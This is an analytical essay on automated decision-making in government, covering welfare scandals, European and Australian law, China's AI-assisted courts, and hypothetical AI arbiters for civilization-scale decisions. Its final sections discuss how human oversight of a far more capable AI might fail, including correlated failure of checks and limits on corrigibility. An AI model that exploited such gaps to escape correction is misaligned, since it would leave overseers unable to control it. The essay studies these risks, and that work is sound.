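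Michigan offers the strongest case for involving a human. Fraud means giving false information on purpose. A mismatch between two databases can't show what someone intended, but talking to the person might. In 15% of the reversals the state counted in 2017, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, and in another 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the original decision.

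In the Netherlands, officials were already involved in the tax authority's decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR might therefore not have solved the problem, since the authority could at least argue that its decisions were not "solely" automated. Officials who couldn't see the reasons for a score had difficulty questioning it. Better-informed officials might have done so, though experiments on automation bias give reasons for doubt. But even an official who fully understood a score's flaws would still have been bound by the "all or nothing" rule, which the court upheld.

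Governments can also wrong people for years without using an algorithm. The Venice Commission compares the Dutch scandal with one in Norway, where the welfare administration misread European law for years and stopped people from taking certain benefits abroad. Prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, largely relied on the administration's reading, and some people went to prison for fraud they hadn't committed. In Ireland, the state unlawfully charged elderly people for residential care for nearly three decades.

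### The case for automating anyway

Human decisions are slow. The Dutch compensation scheme gives each parent a personal case handler, and at the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff, but it had finished only 11,200 of 19,903 objections. Palmen's letter estimates that the committee assessing parents' additional damages individually would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving waiting parents to faster routes that use standard amounts. A family with rent to pay may reasonably prefer a payment set by a good formula now to a careful individual assessment a decade or more later.

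Humans also make mistakes when they are trying to be generous. A fuller assessment found that about 14,740 Dutch parents who had failed the scheme's quick first check were victims. Of the objections it decided, the scheme fully upheld 21% and partly upheld another 16%. Those are only the cases that somebody thought worth disputing, so the overall error rate is surely lower.

Two officials can read the same file differently, while a fixed program gives the same answer every time. This consistency also makes the program easy to test. Anyone who had run the case of the woman with 13 fortnights of work through Robodebt's formula would have found the fault before any letters went out. The Venice Commission similarly says that bias nobody can see in single decisions may become visible once a model has aggregated thousands of them. The Dutch data protection authority could point to citizenship as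 an input, which is much easier than proving that one official distrusts foreigners.

A faulty program is also easier to correct than thousands of people. Michigan stopped its computer from deciding fraud cases alone without having to retrain anybody. It is harder to put things right for the people a program has already decided about, as the Dutch budget shows.

Applying one rule to every case makes software easy to correct, but it also makes errors dangerous because they are correlated. Suppose an agency decides N = 10,000 cases and each has a p = 5% chance of being wrong. If different officials err independently, the expected number of wrong decisions is Np = 500, with a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), or about 22, so the total will almost always be close to 500. Now suppose that all the cases depend on one formula, which has a 5% chance of getting all 10,000 wrong and a 95% chance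 of getting them all right. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 500, but the standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), or about 2,180.

Real systems lie between these extremes. Officials share manuals and prejudices, as the Norwegian case shows, and averaging income was harmless for people with steady earnings. But an agency that compares only average error rates will miss the difference.

One advantage of correlated errors is that a single successful appeal can reveal them all. A tribunal's finding that averaging can't prove a debt casts doubt on every averaged debt, whereas an appeal over one official's misreading of a file gives little reason to doubt other decisions. Australia had such rulings for years but treated each as a problem with one person's debt. Automated administration therefore seems to need a rule that ordinary appeals lack, requiring an agency to stop using a formula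 once someone wins an appeal because it is wrong, and to reopen the other cases, including those of people who never complained.

### How the law has responded

Germany limits which decisions a machine may make. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Discretion means that the official may choose between several lawful outcomes, and a margin of judgment is room to decide whether a vague legal term fits the facts. The Act also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a person raises and that the automatic process would miss. Tax and social security have looser provisions that permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

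Section 35a is sensible in principle, but it would have helped little in these scandals. Calculating a welfare debt involves no discretion, so Robodebt could have met its no-discretion condition. The Dutch tax authority insisted that it had no discretion either, and for years the highest court agreed. A test like Germany's therefore has the perverse side effect of making a rule easier to automate lawfully the more rigid and harsh it is.

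In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that lets authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone, under certain conditions. The authority must tell people that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. If someone appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone. It must also be able to explain to people, in detail and in a form they can understand, how the algorithm handled their case. Because this requires officials to understand the algorithm, the Council ruled out self-learning algorithms as the sole basis for a decision if they can revise their own rules without the authority's control and approval.

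The Dutch risk model was self-learning, but it only selected cases for an official to examine, so a ban on using such models as the *sole* basis for a decision might not have covered it. The French conditions would have been more useful against Robodebt, even though its formula was not self-learning. An official who had to reconsider the woman's debt without relying on the algorithm would have had no other evidence for it.

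In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court considered whether a machine can make a legal decision. The tax office had sent a taxpayer a letter in which it appeared to say that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He borrowed money and paid, but the tax office then told him that he still owed interest. An official had typed some details into a template, and a computer had produced the letter, which the official hadn't seen before it went out. The court held, by two to one, that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had considered waiving the interest, so there was no decision, and the tax office wasn't bound by the letter.

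The individual lost in *Pintarich*, although the ruling appears to favour human decision-making. The same reasoning could hurt someone refused a licence by a computer, because Australian law often gives people a right to challenge a "decision", and the computer's refusal might not count as one. Justice Kerr, who dissented, warned that automated systems were already making the assumption that decisions involve a human mind outdated. Parliament can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision, as the social security legislation does. People can then challenge the output, but the law attributes it to an official who may never have seen it.

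The royal commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language and independent scrutiny of the algorithms. The government consulted on such a framework from November 2024 to January 2025. In September 2025 it agreed to pay Robodebt's victims A$475 million on top of the A$112 million in compensation from the earlier settlement. Its 2025 oversight bill obliges agencies to assist the Ombudsman's investigations. But Parliament also passed a law that year that retrospectively validated income apportionment, a different method of spreading income across benefit periods, which officials had used for years without a proper legal basis.

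The main change for 2026 is that, from 10 December, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs or base substantially on them, and what personal information the programs use. The woman with the A$5,850 bill could then learn from a privacy policy that software may have calculated her debt. She would still need another law to find out how the software calculated it, or to have a person look at her payslips.

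## How much do China's smart courts leave to AI?

China has probably brought AI into its courts more thoroughly than any other country, but officially no machine there decides a case. Software reads the files, finds similar cases, suggests sentences, drafts judgments and flags rulings that look unusual, and a judge then signs the judgment. How much the judge still decides depends on the order of these steps and on who set up the software.

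### What the name covers

"Smart courts" is the official name for a national programme to digitise court work. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) give an insider's account in *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*, as Xu ran the information centre of the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. They divide the programme's applications into public services, trials, enforcement and management. People can file a case, attend mediation or follow a hearing online. Enforcement judges can trace a debtor's property and auction it online. Much of this isn't adjudication, and a court in any country might want it.

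Three specialised internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, go furthest in moving cases online. They handled 70,635 cases in 2023 and held 99.71% of hearings remotely, according to *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But even when a hearing is remote, a human judge can still decide the case without AI.

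The tools that matter for a right to a human decision are those that affect the result, and they predate the smart-court programme. A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to *China*, an overview from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. By 2023, more than 97% of Chinese courts had software that automatically sends judges similar cases, and 91% had sentencing tools, according to a report cited in Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*. These percentages don't measure how often a judge decided differently because of a tool.

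### A theft case in Shanghai's 206 system

The best-studied example is the 206 system, which Shanghai's High People's Court developed with the AI company iFlyTek for criminal cases. More than 400 officials from the courts, police and prosecution service advised about 300 iFlyTek staff on the legal standards to build into it.

Suppose the police arrest a man for stealing a phone. The software first checks whether the file contains each required piece of evidence. The project initially concentrated on these checks because officials blamed wrong verdicts partly on weak or illegal evidence and careless examination of it. In 2019 a Shanghai police officer claimed that the software made it impossible to fabricate or omit evidence. I doubt that it prevents fabrication, because a checklist that catches a missing witness statement can't show that a witness lied.

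The prosecutor must then decide whether to keep the man in custody, and the system suggests an answer. It also finds similar past cases and predicts his sentence. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) reports that the prediction uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. Two men who stole the same model of phone might get different predictions because one had a steady job.

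The prediction may affect the man before he sees a judge. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the defendant goes through a procedure that offers leniency in return for a guilty plea. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show the defendant the predicted range, say three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now. His lawyer has no access to the system and may not know that the prosecutor used it. The man in Shanghai can't challenge the algorithm, whereas the phone customer in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* was entitled to an explanation of a credit check.

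Finally, a judge considers the prosecutor's recommendation, and the system can give the judge a suggested sentence too.

Wu and Lin's full study, *Access to technology, access to justice* (2025), used data from Shanghai's procuratorate. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with the system, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Wu and Lin also think the system reduced arbitrary detention.

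The higher acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations got better. But if judges consult the same system as prosecutors, the two will agree more often even when the recommended sentence is bad. Prosecutors may also have used the system more in easy cases. Wu and Lin report from their fieldwork that prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the recommended sentence once they had seen it, even when the facts seemed to call for a different one. This is a form of automation bias. As a simple remedy, they suggest making judges form an opinion before they see the recommendation.

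### The Supreme Court's own language model

In November 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, a large language model for legal work. Sprick lists four sources of training data: almost 160 million published judgments, a smaller collection of selected and edited cases, a library of laws and legal writing, and an internal website that gives court staff guidance on applying the law. The court manages all four, so it can influence what the model learns through the cases it publishes, selects and edits.

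Faxin's promoters advertise its "correct political orientation", and one of its developers says a legal model's values need to be consistent with the state's official list, the Socialist Core Values. A laboratory at Tsinghua University built Faxin with Modelbest, a company whose investors include Huawei, the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen, and a state-owned liquor maker. Sprick found no public test results for Faxin. Other Chinese legal models he discusses were good at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing and applying specific articles of law.

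A judge may never open Faxin directly, because other court software can use it in the background. A Shanghai courts' tender for the second phase of the city's "digital court" requires the supplier to connect Faxin to the judges' case system, have it compare each new case with the national case library, and score every match. The system is supposed to show judges matches that score 70 or more automatically. Judges can also run their own searches.

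In the same tender, the court asks for 95 kinds of alert to make judges apply the law uniformly, on matters such as fines for fraud and suspended sentences for assault. It also wants the software to suggest sentencing ranges for three offences: dangerous driving, obstructing officials and attacking police officers. For the last two, the software must also warn the judge about the risk of a public reaction. Another feature would show the judge a profile of each party, including their credit and any history of petitioning the authorities. A tender describes what a court wants to buy, so it doesn't prove that all of these features exist or work, but it is good evidence of what the court thinks a judge should see.

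### Shenzhen's 744 cases per judge

Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, has the most ambitious system based on language models, built on the Supreme Court's model. The developers divided court work into five stages and 85 procedures and asked which parts of each a machine could help with, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's report on the court's white paper, *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026). Courts across the city began using the system for civil and commercial cases in June 2024, and later for administrative and criminal cases.

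When someone files a case, the software helps check the application, then extracts the parties, dates, sums and evidence from the file. In some cases this reduces a day's reading to less than an hour. Before the hearing, the software suggests a list of disputed issues and an outline of questions. After the hearing, the judge decides the facts, the law and the result before the software drafts the judgment. By the end of August 2026, the software had helped draft 678,000 documents.

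The court reported that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the provincial average (Zheng, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, citing the court's social media post). Nobody outside the court seems to have checked these figures, and the white paper itself attributes part of the increase to changes in management, specialisation and staff motivation.

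Over roughly 250 working days, 744 cases come to about three a day, compared with two a day in 2024. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 2 hours and 40 minutes for each case, down from about 4 hours. A judge can spend as long thinking about each case as before only if the software saves at least 80 minutes of paperwork per case, and the court's figures don't show whether it does. These are crude averages, since many cases are simple and judges have assistants.

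The court also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48% and that higher courts changed or sent back judgments 65% less often. These figures are less impressive because both levels of court in Shenzhen helped develop and test the system, so the appeal judges may not have reached their views independently. If trial and appeal judges rely on the same summary of a file, they may miss the same fact.

Zheng reports that the system will spread to dozens more cities. In September 2026 the Supreme Court was testing the system's functions in 23 courts in 11 provinces, through the national case-handling platform (百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026)). AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti con l'AI* raises the concern that other cities may lack people who understand both the technology and the law.

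### The rule that the judge decides

The main national rule is *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Supreme People's Court issued in 2022. Under Article 5, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. Its results are only for reference, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

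Senior judges continue to say that humans must decide cases. In September 2025, Liu Guixiang of the Supreme People's Court stressed that humans must make final decisions, and he warned of bias and a lack of transparency (Yoo 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). Shenzhen's guidelines of April 2026 forbid using AI to issue judgments.

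As written, Article 5 is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions, and Latvia's automatic debt rulings would plainly violate it. But Article 5 is mainly about the judge's power and gives the parties few rights they can claim. The man accused of stealing a phone isn't a user of the 206 system, so a "user's" right to refuse AI wouldn't let him stop the prosecutor from consulting it.

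### Drafts, alerts and the duty to explain

The Shenzhen court says that its system may not replace a judge's view with "one-click" conclusions. In Kunshan, a city in Jiangsu province, a judge appears to have let the system propose the outcome first. The state broadcaster CGTN reported approvingly that the judge, Zhao Yating, generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with a single click after a hearing about a property company's duty of safety. She said the language needed work but that "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory", which is an odd thing to say about an outcome she had already decided herself.

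In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) reports that judges in one Jiangsu court called their platform "multiple-choice justice" because it left them little room to add their own views. A judge approves the text in both courts. But the Shenzhen judge, if the software works as described, reaches a conclusion before seeing a draft, while the judges in these Jiangsu examples seem to start from the machine's conclusion and look for reasons to reject it.

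Jiangsu's High People's Court also has a platform that compares a judge's sentence with a predicted one and issues a warning if the gap is too large. Suppose the prediction is p months, the judge's sentence is s months, and the platform measures the gap as

d = |s − p| / p.

If the system predicts 12 months and the judge chooses 18, d is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. With a threshold of 30%, the judge gets a warning, which the judge can avoid by choosing 15 months instead, because that lowers d to 25%. The defendant's sentence is then three months shorter, although nobody ordered the reduction, and a later version of the system may learn from a record that contains 15 months instead of 18.

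The 2022 opinions do not require Chinese judges to consult AI or to explain why they depart from its recommendations. Some press accounts had claimed earlier that year that judges had to consult AI in every case and justify in writing any refusal to follow it. Chen reported in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that AI had a role in every verdict, based on the article by Xu and colleagues. That article describes software that recommends laws and similar cases and corrects errors in documents, but it mentions no duty to consult the software or explain a departure from it.

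Luo's research supports a narrower claim. Drawing on fieldwork and court documents, Luo reports that judges have to search for similar cases before they rule, and that some systems flag draft rulings that diverge from those cases. According to Luo, judges must then justify the divergence to the court's leadership before going ahead. The evidence is credible, but it doesn't show how many courts do this. The duty to explain therefore seems to be a management practice in some courts, and I found no national law that imposes the stronger version.

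The practice can coexist with the right to refuse AI because the 2022 opinions allow AI to assist both judges, who can decline its help, and "judicial supervision and management". Article 10 encourages warnings about deviating rulings, so a judge who ignores every AI suggestion may still have to deal with a warning.

### Consistency, and whom it serves

The official argument for all this is consistency, and it is a serious one. Two people who commit the same theft in the same circumstances shouldn't get different sentences because they had different judges. Judges have authority to apply the law, and a judge who sentences by personal taste arguably exceeds that authority. Consistency can therefore make a court more legitimate as well as more popular.

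It may also make corruption harder. The purposes of the 2022 opinions include protecting the courts from corruption and undue influence (Svetlicinii, 2022, *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*). If a property developer is friendly with the head of a town's court, a judge who does the developer a favour may have to produce a ruling that looks unlike others of its kind, and an alert visible outside the town could expose it. The Supreme Court's 2026 work report counted 995 local court staff whom investigators had disciplined (Zhu and Finder, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*). I haven't seen evidence that the software reduced such misconduct, and Shenzhen's headline figures are about speed and appeals.

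An honest judge with an unusual case triggers the same alert as a bribed judge. Someone has to look at the facts to tell them apart, and that person is usually the judge's superior. Luo quotes a provincial high court that described the change as a move to "algorithm-watching-person". Zhu and Finder describe a national platform that allows each case to be supervised from start to finish, alongside a system in which senior court leaders review judges' work. Judges who want to avoid scrutiny therefore have a good reason to stay under the threshold for an alert.

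Consistency is also weaker evidence of good judgment when all the judges use the same tool. If ten judges separately conclude that a theft deserves a year in prison, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if they had all first seen "12 months" on a screen, because then they may all share one mistake, as with Robodebt. Consistency helps legitimacy only when judges follow a standard that someone had the authority to set and that the people affected can find out about. Luo writes that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a "similar case".

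Critics of smart courts sometimes compare them with an independent judiciary that China didn't have. Court leaders supervised judges before the alerts existed, and Luo accepts that judicial independence was "long off the table". More control from Beijing might be an improvement for someone facing a judge with local friends, but probably not for someone suing over a matter that Beijing cares about.

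### Who moves the result

Many people affected the sentence for the stolen phone. The legislature set the range. Judges in earlier cases produced the data, and officials and engineers chose the variables. Someone decided how similar an earlier case must be for the system to show it to the judge, and someone else decided how far a sentence may depart from the prediction before the system flags it. The judge then signed the judgment and took responsibility for it.

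If Jiangsu's court leaders lowered the threshold in the earlier example from 30% to 10%, the judge would get a warning for any sentence above 13.2 months or below 10.8. The criminal code would stay the same, and the judge would still have the formal power to impose 18 months. But sentences in thousands of cases would probably move closer to the prediction, without any court ruling on the change that a defendant could appeal.

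Some of the people with this influence do have authority. The Supreme People's Court already guides lower courts through interpretations and model cases, and Article 13 of the 2022 opinions puts it in charge of the overall design. But Xu and colleagues explain that local courts pay for and run many of their own systems, which leaves many choices to local officials and their suppliers. iFlyTek has supplied systems like Shanghai's to courts in several other provinces. A Chinese law professor quoted by Chen warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". An engineer with no judicial appointment may affect more sentences than any judge in the province by adjusting how the software weighs a victim's forgiveness.

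The opinions require developers to let "authoritative entities" examine and test how a system works. But Wu and Lin found that companies keep the algorithms closed by claiming trade secrecy, so in practice a defence lawyer can't examine them. The rule that only the judge is responsible can make this worse, because a defendant who complains about the software will be told, correctly, that the software didn't decide anything.

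An AI system could gain much of the power of an AI arbiter in this way, without any law authorising it to rule, if courts bought AI assistants and judges found it easier to agree with them. China's courts haven't clearly reached that point. Judging how close they are would require data on how often judges depart from the AI's suggestions and what happens to judges who do. Shenzhen's system logs the points at which its judges make decisions, so the court may already have some of this data.

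## What changes when an AI decides for a whole civilization?

The wrong decisions described so far harmed, at worst, several hundred thousand people, and a court or parliament could eventually step in. A civilization-scale decision binds most or all people, often including future ones, and may be hard or impossible to reverse. No AI has made one yet. Most people who have written about the possibility are philosophers and AI researchers, and many came to it by asking how long an institution could last.

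### Who foresees AI arbiters, and for what

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers used AGI to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its founders' goals for at least millions of years. Written rules are much less durable because they don't cover everything. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An AI could learn the founders' intentions from long conversations about difficult cases, then rule on questions the founders never considered.

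The institution would keep copies of this AI in many places. When a hard question came up, it would start a fresh copy, whose values had had no chance to drift from the original, and give it only the information it needed to decide. It could also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. The AI would be applying a standard to new cases and its decisions would be binding, so it would be an arbiter at the centre of the institution even if the founders didn't call it one.

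In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a "Constitutional-AGI" that police and military robots would obey whenever a constitution was unclear or in dispute. He compares this to Americans summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court. His summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that the ghosts' views would be "decisive", so they would be arbiters rather than advisers.

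Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty between them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them will dominate. They would use AI tools for arbitration and a third party to enforce the deal. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* makes a more modest proposal to write neutral AI adjudicators into ordinary contracts, with appeals to a human and audits of a sample of the rulings.

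An arbiter might also choose which values become permanent, even if nobody asked it to. Founders who told an AI to protect "human dignity" for a million years would leave the AI to decide most of what those words mean. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a cautious institution could shield its AIs from arguments that might change their values, and that doing this to the extreme would halt progress in philosophy. The power to decide which arguments to block would then be among the most important in the world.

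There is good reason to doubt that any of this would last. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that it is feasible, and admit they can't exclude every way in which an AI's values might drift. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he calls this a weak point of his own case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. The historical evidence is mixed. Death removes many rulers, but Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Even so, a ruling that lasted far less than a million years could still bind everyone now alive for the rest of their lives.

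### Dividing the resources beyond Earth

Suppose several states will soon be able to send self-replicating spacecraft to other stars, and none knows which will be first. They sign a treaty to have an AI divide everything beyond Earth "fairly" among the world's states, and they agree that nobody may ever reopen the result.

Giving up the right to reopen the treaty makes sense because the treaty works like insurance, and that insurance is worthless if whoever creates the most advanced AI can renegotiate afterwards. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that nobody yet knows who that will be, and that most people would prefer a secure, modest share to a small chance of getting everything.

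Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are within reach if there are no other civilizations. Dividing them "fairly" could plausibly mean equal shares for countries or equal shares for people. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations gets an equal share, a country of 10,000 people, about the size of Tuvalu, gets 0.52% of the stars, the same as India. If each of the world's roughly 8 billion people gets an equal share, the small country gets 0.000125%, about 4,000 times less.

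Even the smaller share comes to more than a trillion stars, or 125 million for each inhabitant. If people want resources mainly to live well, the choice between the rules hardly matters, as long as everyone gets something. Bostrom and colleagues argue similarly that when there is enough wealth, the most important thing is to make sure nobody's share is zero. But a state may want stars for power, or to settle them with people who share its religion, and then a 4,000-fold difference matters a great deal.

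Counting people is also hard. If digital minds count as people, a state could raise its share by copying them. The AI could fix a date for the count, but that would leave out everyone born later. Bostrom and colleagues mention a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. They argue that she should share in the benefits because she is exposed to the risks of creating it, so her claim doesn't depend on how well her government negotiated.

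MacAskill argues that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first owners could keep them indefinitely. The spacecraft he describes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so a later court could send the settlers a new ruling, but they could ignore it if nobody could remove them.

### Six differences from an ordinary case

The table compares the division with a dispute over a welfare payment or a debt. The last row concerns the capability gap, the difference in reasoning ability between a decision-maker and those who must check or obey it.

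| | Benefits or court case | Division of resources beyond Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Is there law to apply? | Yes. Statutes and earlier rulings set the standard. | Hardly any. The AI must decide what "fairly" means. |
| Do similar cases allow checking? | Yes. Auditors can compare thousands of files. | No. The case happens once, and many of its effects lie in the distant future. |
| Can a higher body correct errors? | Usually. A tribunal, court or parliament can step in. | No. The states gave up that option in the treaty. |
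| Is the result reversible? | Partly. A state can return money, but not lost years. | Probably not, once settlers can defend what they hold. |
| Does anyone stand outside the decision? | Yes. Most judges and journalists have no stake in it. | No. Everyone alive has a stake, and future people can't speak. |
| How large is the capability gap? | Small. A clerk with the payslips can recalculate a debt. | Perhaps very large. People may be unable to follow the reasoning. |

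The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it contains no formula for dividing it. The AI would therefore have to make the rule before applying it, which is normally a legislature's work. If the states could agree on a formula themselves, they could leave only the calculation to the AI and would hardly need an arbiter.

Similar cases let people measure a system's error rate without understanding how it works. If experts check n of its rulings, chosen at random, and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on rulings of that kind is below about 3/n, or 1% for 300 rulings. The states could test their AI on 300 disputes over fishing rights and get an impressive result, but they would still have to assume that dividing the stars is similar enough to dividing fish for the result to apply.

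These differences don't always occur together. An AI that set fishing quotas for five years at a time would bind whole countries, but it would have treaties to apply, and people could check its record before renewing its mandate. A decision can therefore affect many people without being as hard a case as the division.

### Rost's test for an AI in government

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity in how rulers and ruled think. This assumption went unstated because it had always been true. The philosopher John Rawls, for instance, held that rulers must justify their use of power in terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. This requirement makes little sense if the capability gap is so large that citizens can't understand the justification.

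Rost assesses an arrangement on six dimensions, and he tries each one on an existing institution before he turns to AI:

- Legitimacy: does it have the right to make binding decisions? He uses the risk score in *State v. Loomis*, which could inform a sentence but not determine it.
- Accountability: can overseers see what it does, make it justify itself and impose consequences? Central banks publish minutes, testify to legislatures and can lose their leaders.
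- Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? A Roman dictator had a term of six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days.
- Non-domination: can people contest and control its power, however kindly it uses that power? Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can all check the European Commission, though critics find the checks too weak.
- Subsidiarity: does it decide only what lower levels of government can't handle? National parliaments can make the Commission review a proposal on this ground, but the Commission may then keep it anyway.
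- Institutional resilience: does the rest of the system keep working if it fails? Financial regulation failed this test in 2008.

Rost then imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with a limited job such as checking that states comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep all their other powers. People can override or dissolve the AI, and its mandate needs regular renewal. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job.

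Even so, Rost finds that four of the six dimensions fail for structural reasons, meaning no version of the arrangement avoids the problem. Better design might repair two of these, subsidiarity and resilience. Courts could enforce the limits of the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check one another. Repairing the other two, legitimacy and non-domination, would require new political theory, because existing theories don't explain what justification or control would mean across such a gap. Rost treats the remaining two dimensions, accountability and corrigibility, as technical problems that research might solve.

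The division of the stars is harder than Rost's case in one way, because the states have ruled out both overriding the AI and renewing its mandate. But it may be easier on subsidiarity. Rost worries that an AI's mandate will grow as legislatures hand it more work, as crises push it beyond its limits, and as the boundaries of its job become unclear. An AI that shuts down after one ruling wouldn't run long enough for this to happen, but one that also commands the spacecraft enforcing the ruling would. The states would therefore have good reason to keep the ruling and the enforcement separate.

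### Why the checks may fail together

A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a legislature, which can employ its own economists. If the bank's answers are poor, politicians can replace its governor. Each check works even when another is weak. Rost argues that the checks stop being independent when the gap between an AI and its overseers is large enough, because they all then depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the AI does. Overseers without that ability can't follow the AI's published reasoning, judge its answers to their questions, or know when to impose a penalty.

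Suppose that three bodies examine the AI's division, and that each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw is beyond any human examiner, so that all three are certain to miss it. To keep each body's overall failure rate at 20%, its chance of missing any other flaw must be r, where 0.1 + 0.9r = 0.2, so r is about 11%. The chance that all three miss the flaw is now

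0.1 + 0.9 × r³ ≈ 10.1%.

Each body is as reliable as before, but together they are almost thirteen times more likely to let the flaw through. A fourth body would barely help. The numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of safeguards is weak evidence of safety unless the safeguards fail for different reasons.

Rost probably draws too sharp a contrast with ordinary institutions, though. By his own account, regulators failed together in 2008. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the tax authority and the highest administrative court were both wrong for years, although the judges were able to understand the "all or nothing" rule. Human checks can fail together because people share a legal theory or defer to one another. A large capability gap would add another shared cause of failure, which would be much harder to remove by replacing the people.

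### Could AI help people check an AI?

Rost's paper is conceptual and contains no experiments or measurements, so its conclusions are only as good as its definitions and assumptions. He raises the most obvious objection himself, that a test built from democratic theory is bound to fail a ruler nobody can understand. He replies that the framework isn't rigged, because it gives varied results for existing institutions. That is a fair reply, but those institutions all consist of humans or use simple software, so their results can't show that a lack of cognitive parity causes the failures.

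Rost's claim that a superintelligent AI's reasoning would normally be incomprehensible is more doubtful. He distinguishes this from opacity. The score in *Loomis* was opaque because a company kept its method secret, and disclosure would have solved the problem. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people can't follow it even when they can see all of it. Rost expects this because an AI limited to human ways of thinking would lose its advantage. But finding an answer and justifying it are different tasks. An AI might search through more possible divisions than any human could, then defend its choice in ten pages that a diplomat can check. Rost accepts that if the problem is only opacity, engineering might fix the failure of legitimacy.

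People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning at all. Suppose there are n states, and each values the whole of space at 1. Call state i's share Aᵢ and the value that state places on it vᵢ(Aᵢ). Mathematicians call a division proportional if

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ 1/n for every state i.

Each state can test this by asking whether it values its own share at 1/193 of the total or more. But the test assumes that states should count equally, which is part of what they disagree about. A state may also have no idea what its share is worth if the value depends on technologies that only the AI foresees.

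The state could consult its own AI. Bostrom and colleagues consider a similar rule for a world with "super-persuaders", AIs that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. Consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian had approved the deal. In Rost's test case, the overseers are people whose abilities stay far behind the AI's. He mentions research in which weaker supervisors partly oversee stronger models, but he doesn't include it in the test case. With good advisers, the relevant gap would be the one between the arbiter and a human-AI team, and that gap may be much smaller.

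This is probably the best reply to Rost, but it depends on where the advisers come from. If 193 states all consult versions of one company's model, they get a single opinion, and that model may have the same blind spots as the arbiter. Advisers from competing developers would be better, especially if they could identify a specific false step in the arbiter's reasoning that a person can verify. States that can't build their own adviser would still have to trust one built by someone else.

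### If nobody asks the AI

Without an AI arbiter, the stars would still be divided up. As MacAskill explains, under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when space settlement begins could keep that power indefinitely. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Either outcome could leave the girl in Azerbaijan with nothing, and could be as permanent as the AI's ruling.

People also have a poor record with irreversible decisions. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France against whom Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. The Pope was no more intelligent than the Cathars and could have explained his reasons in terms they understood, but that did not protect them.

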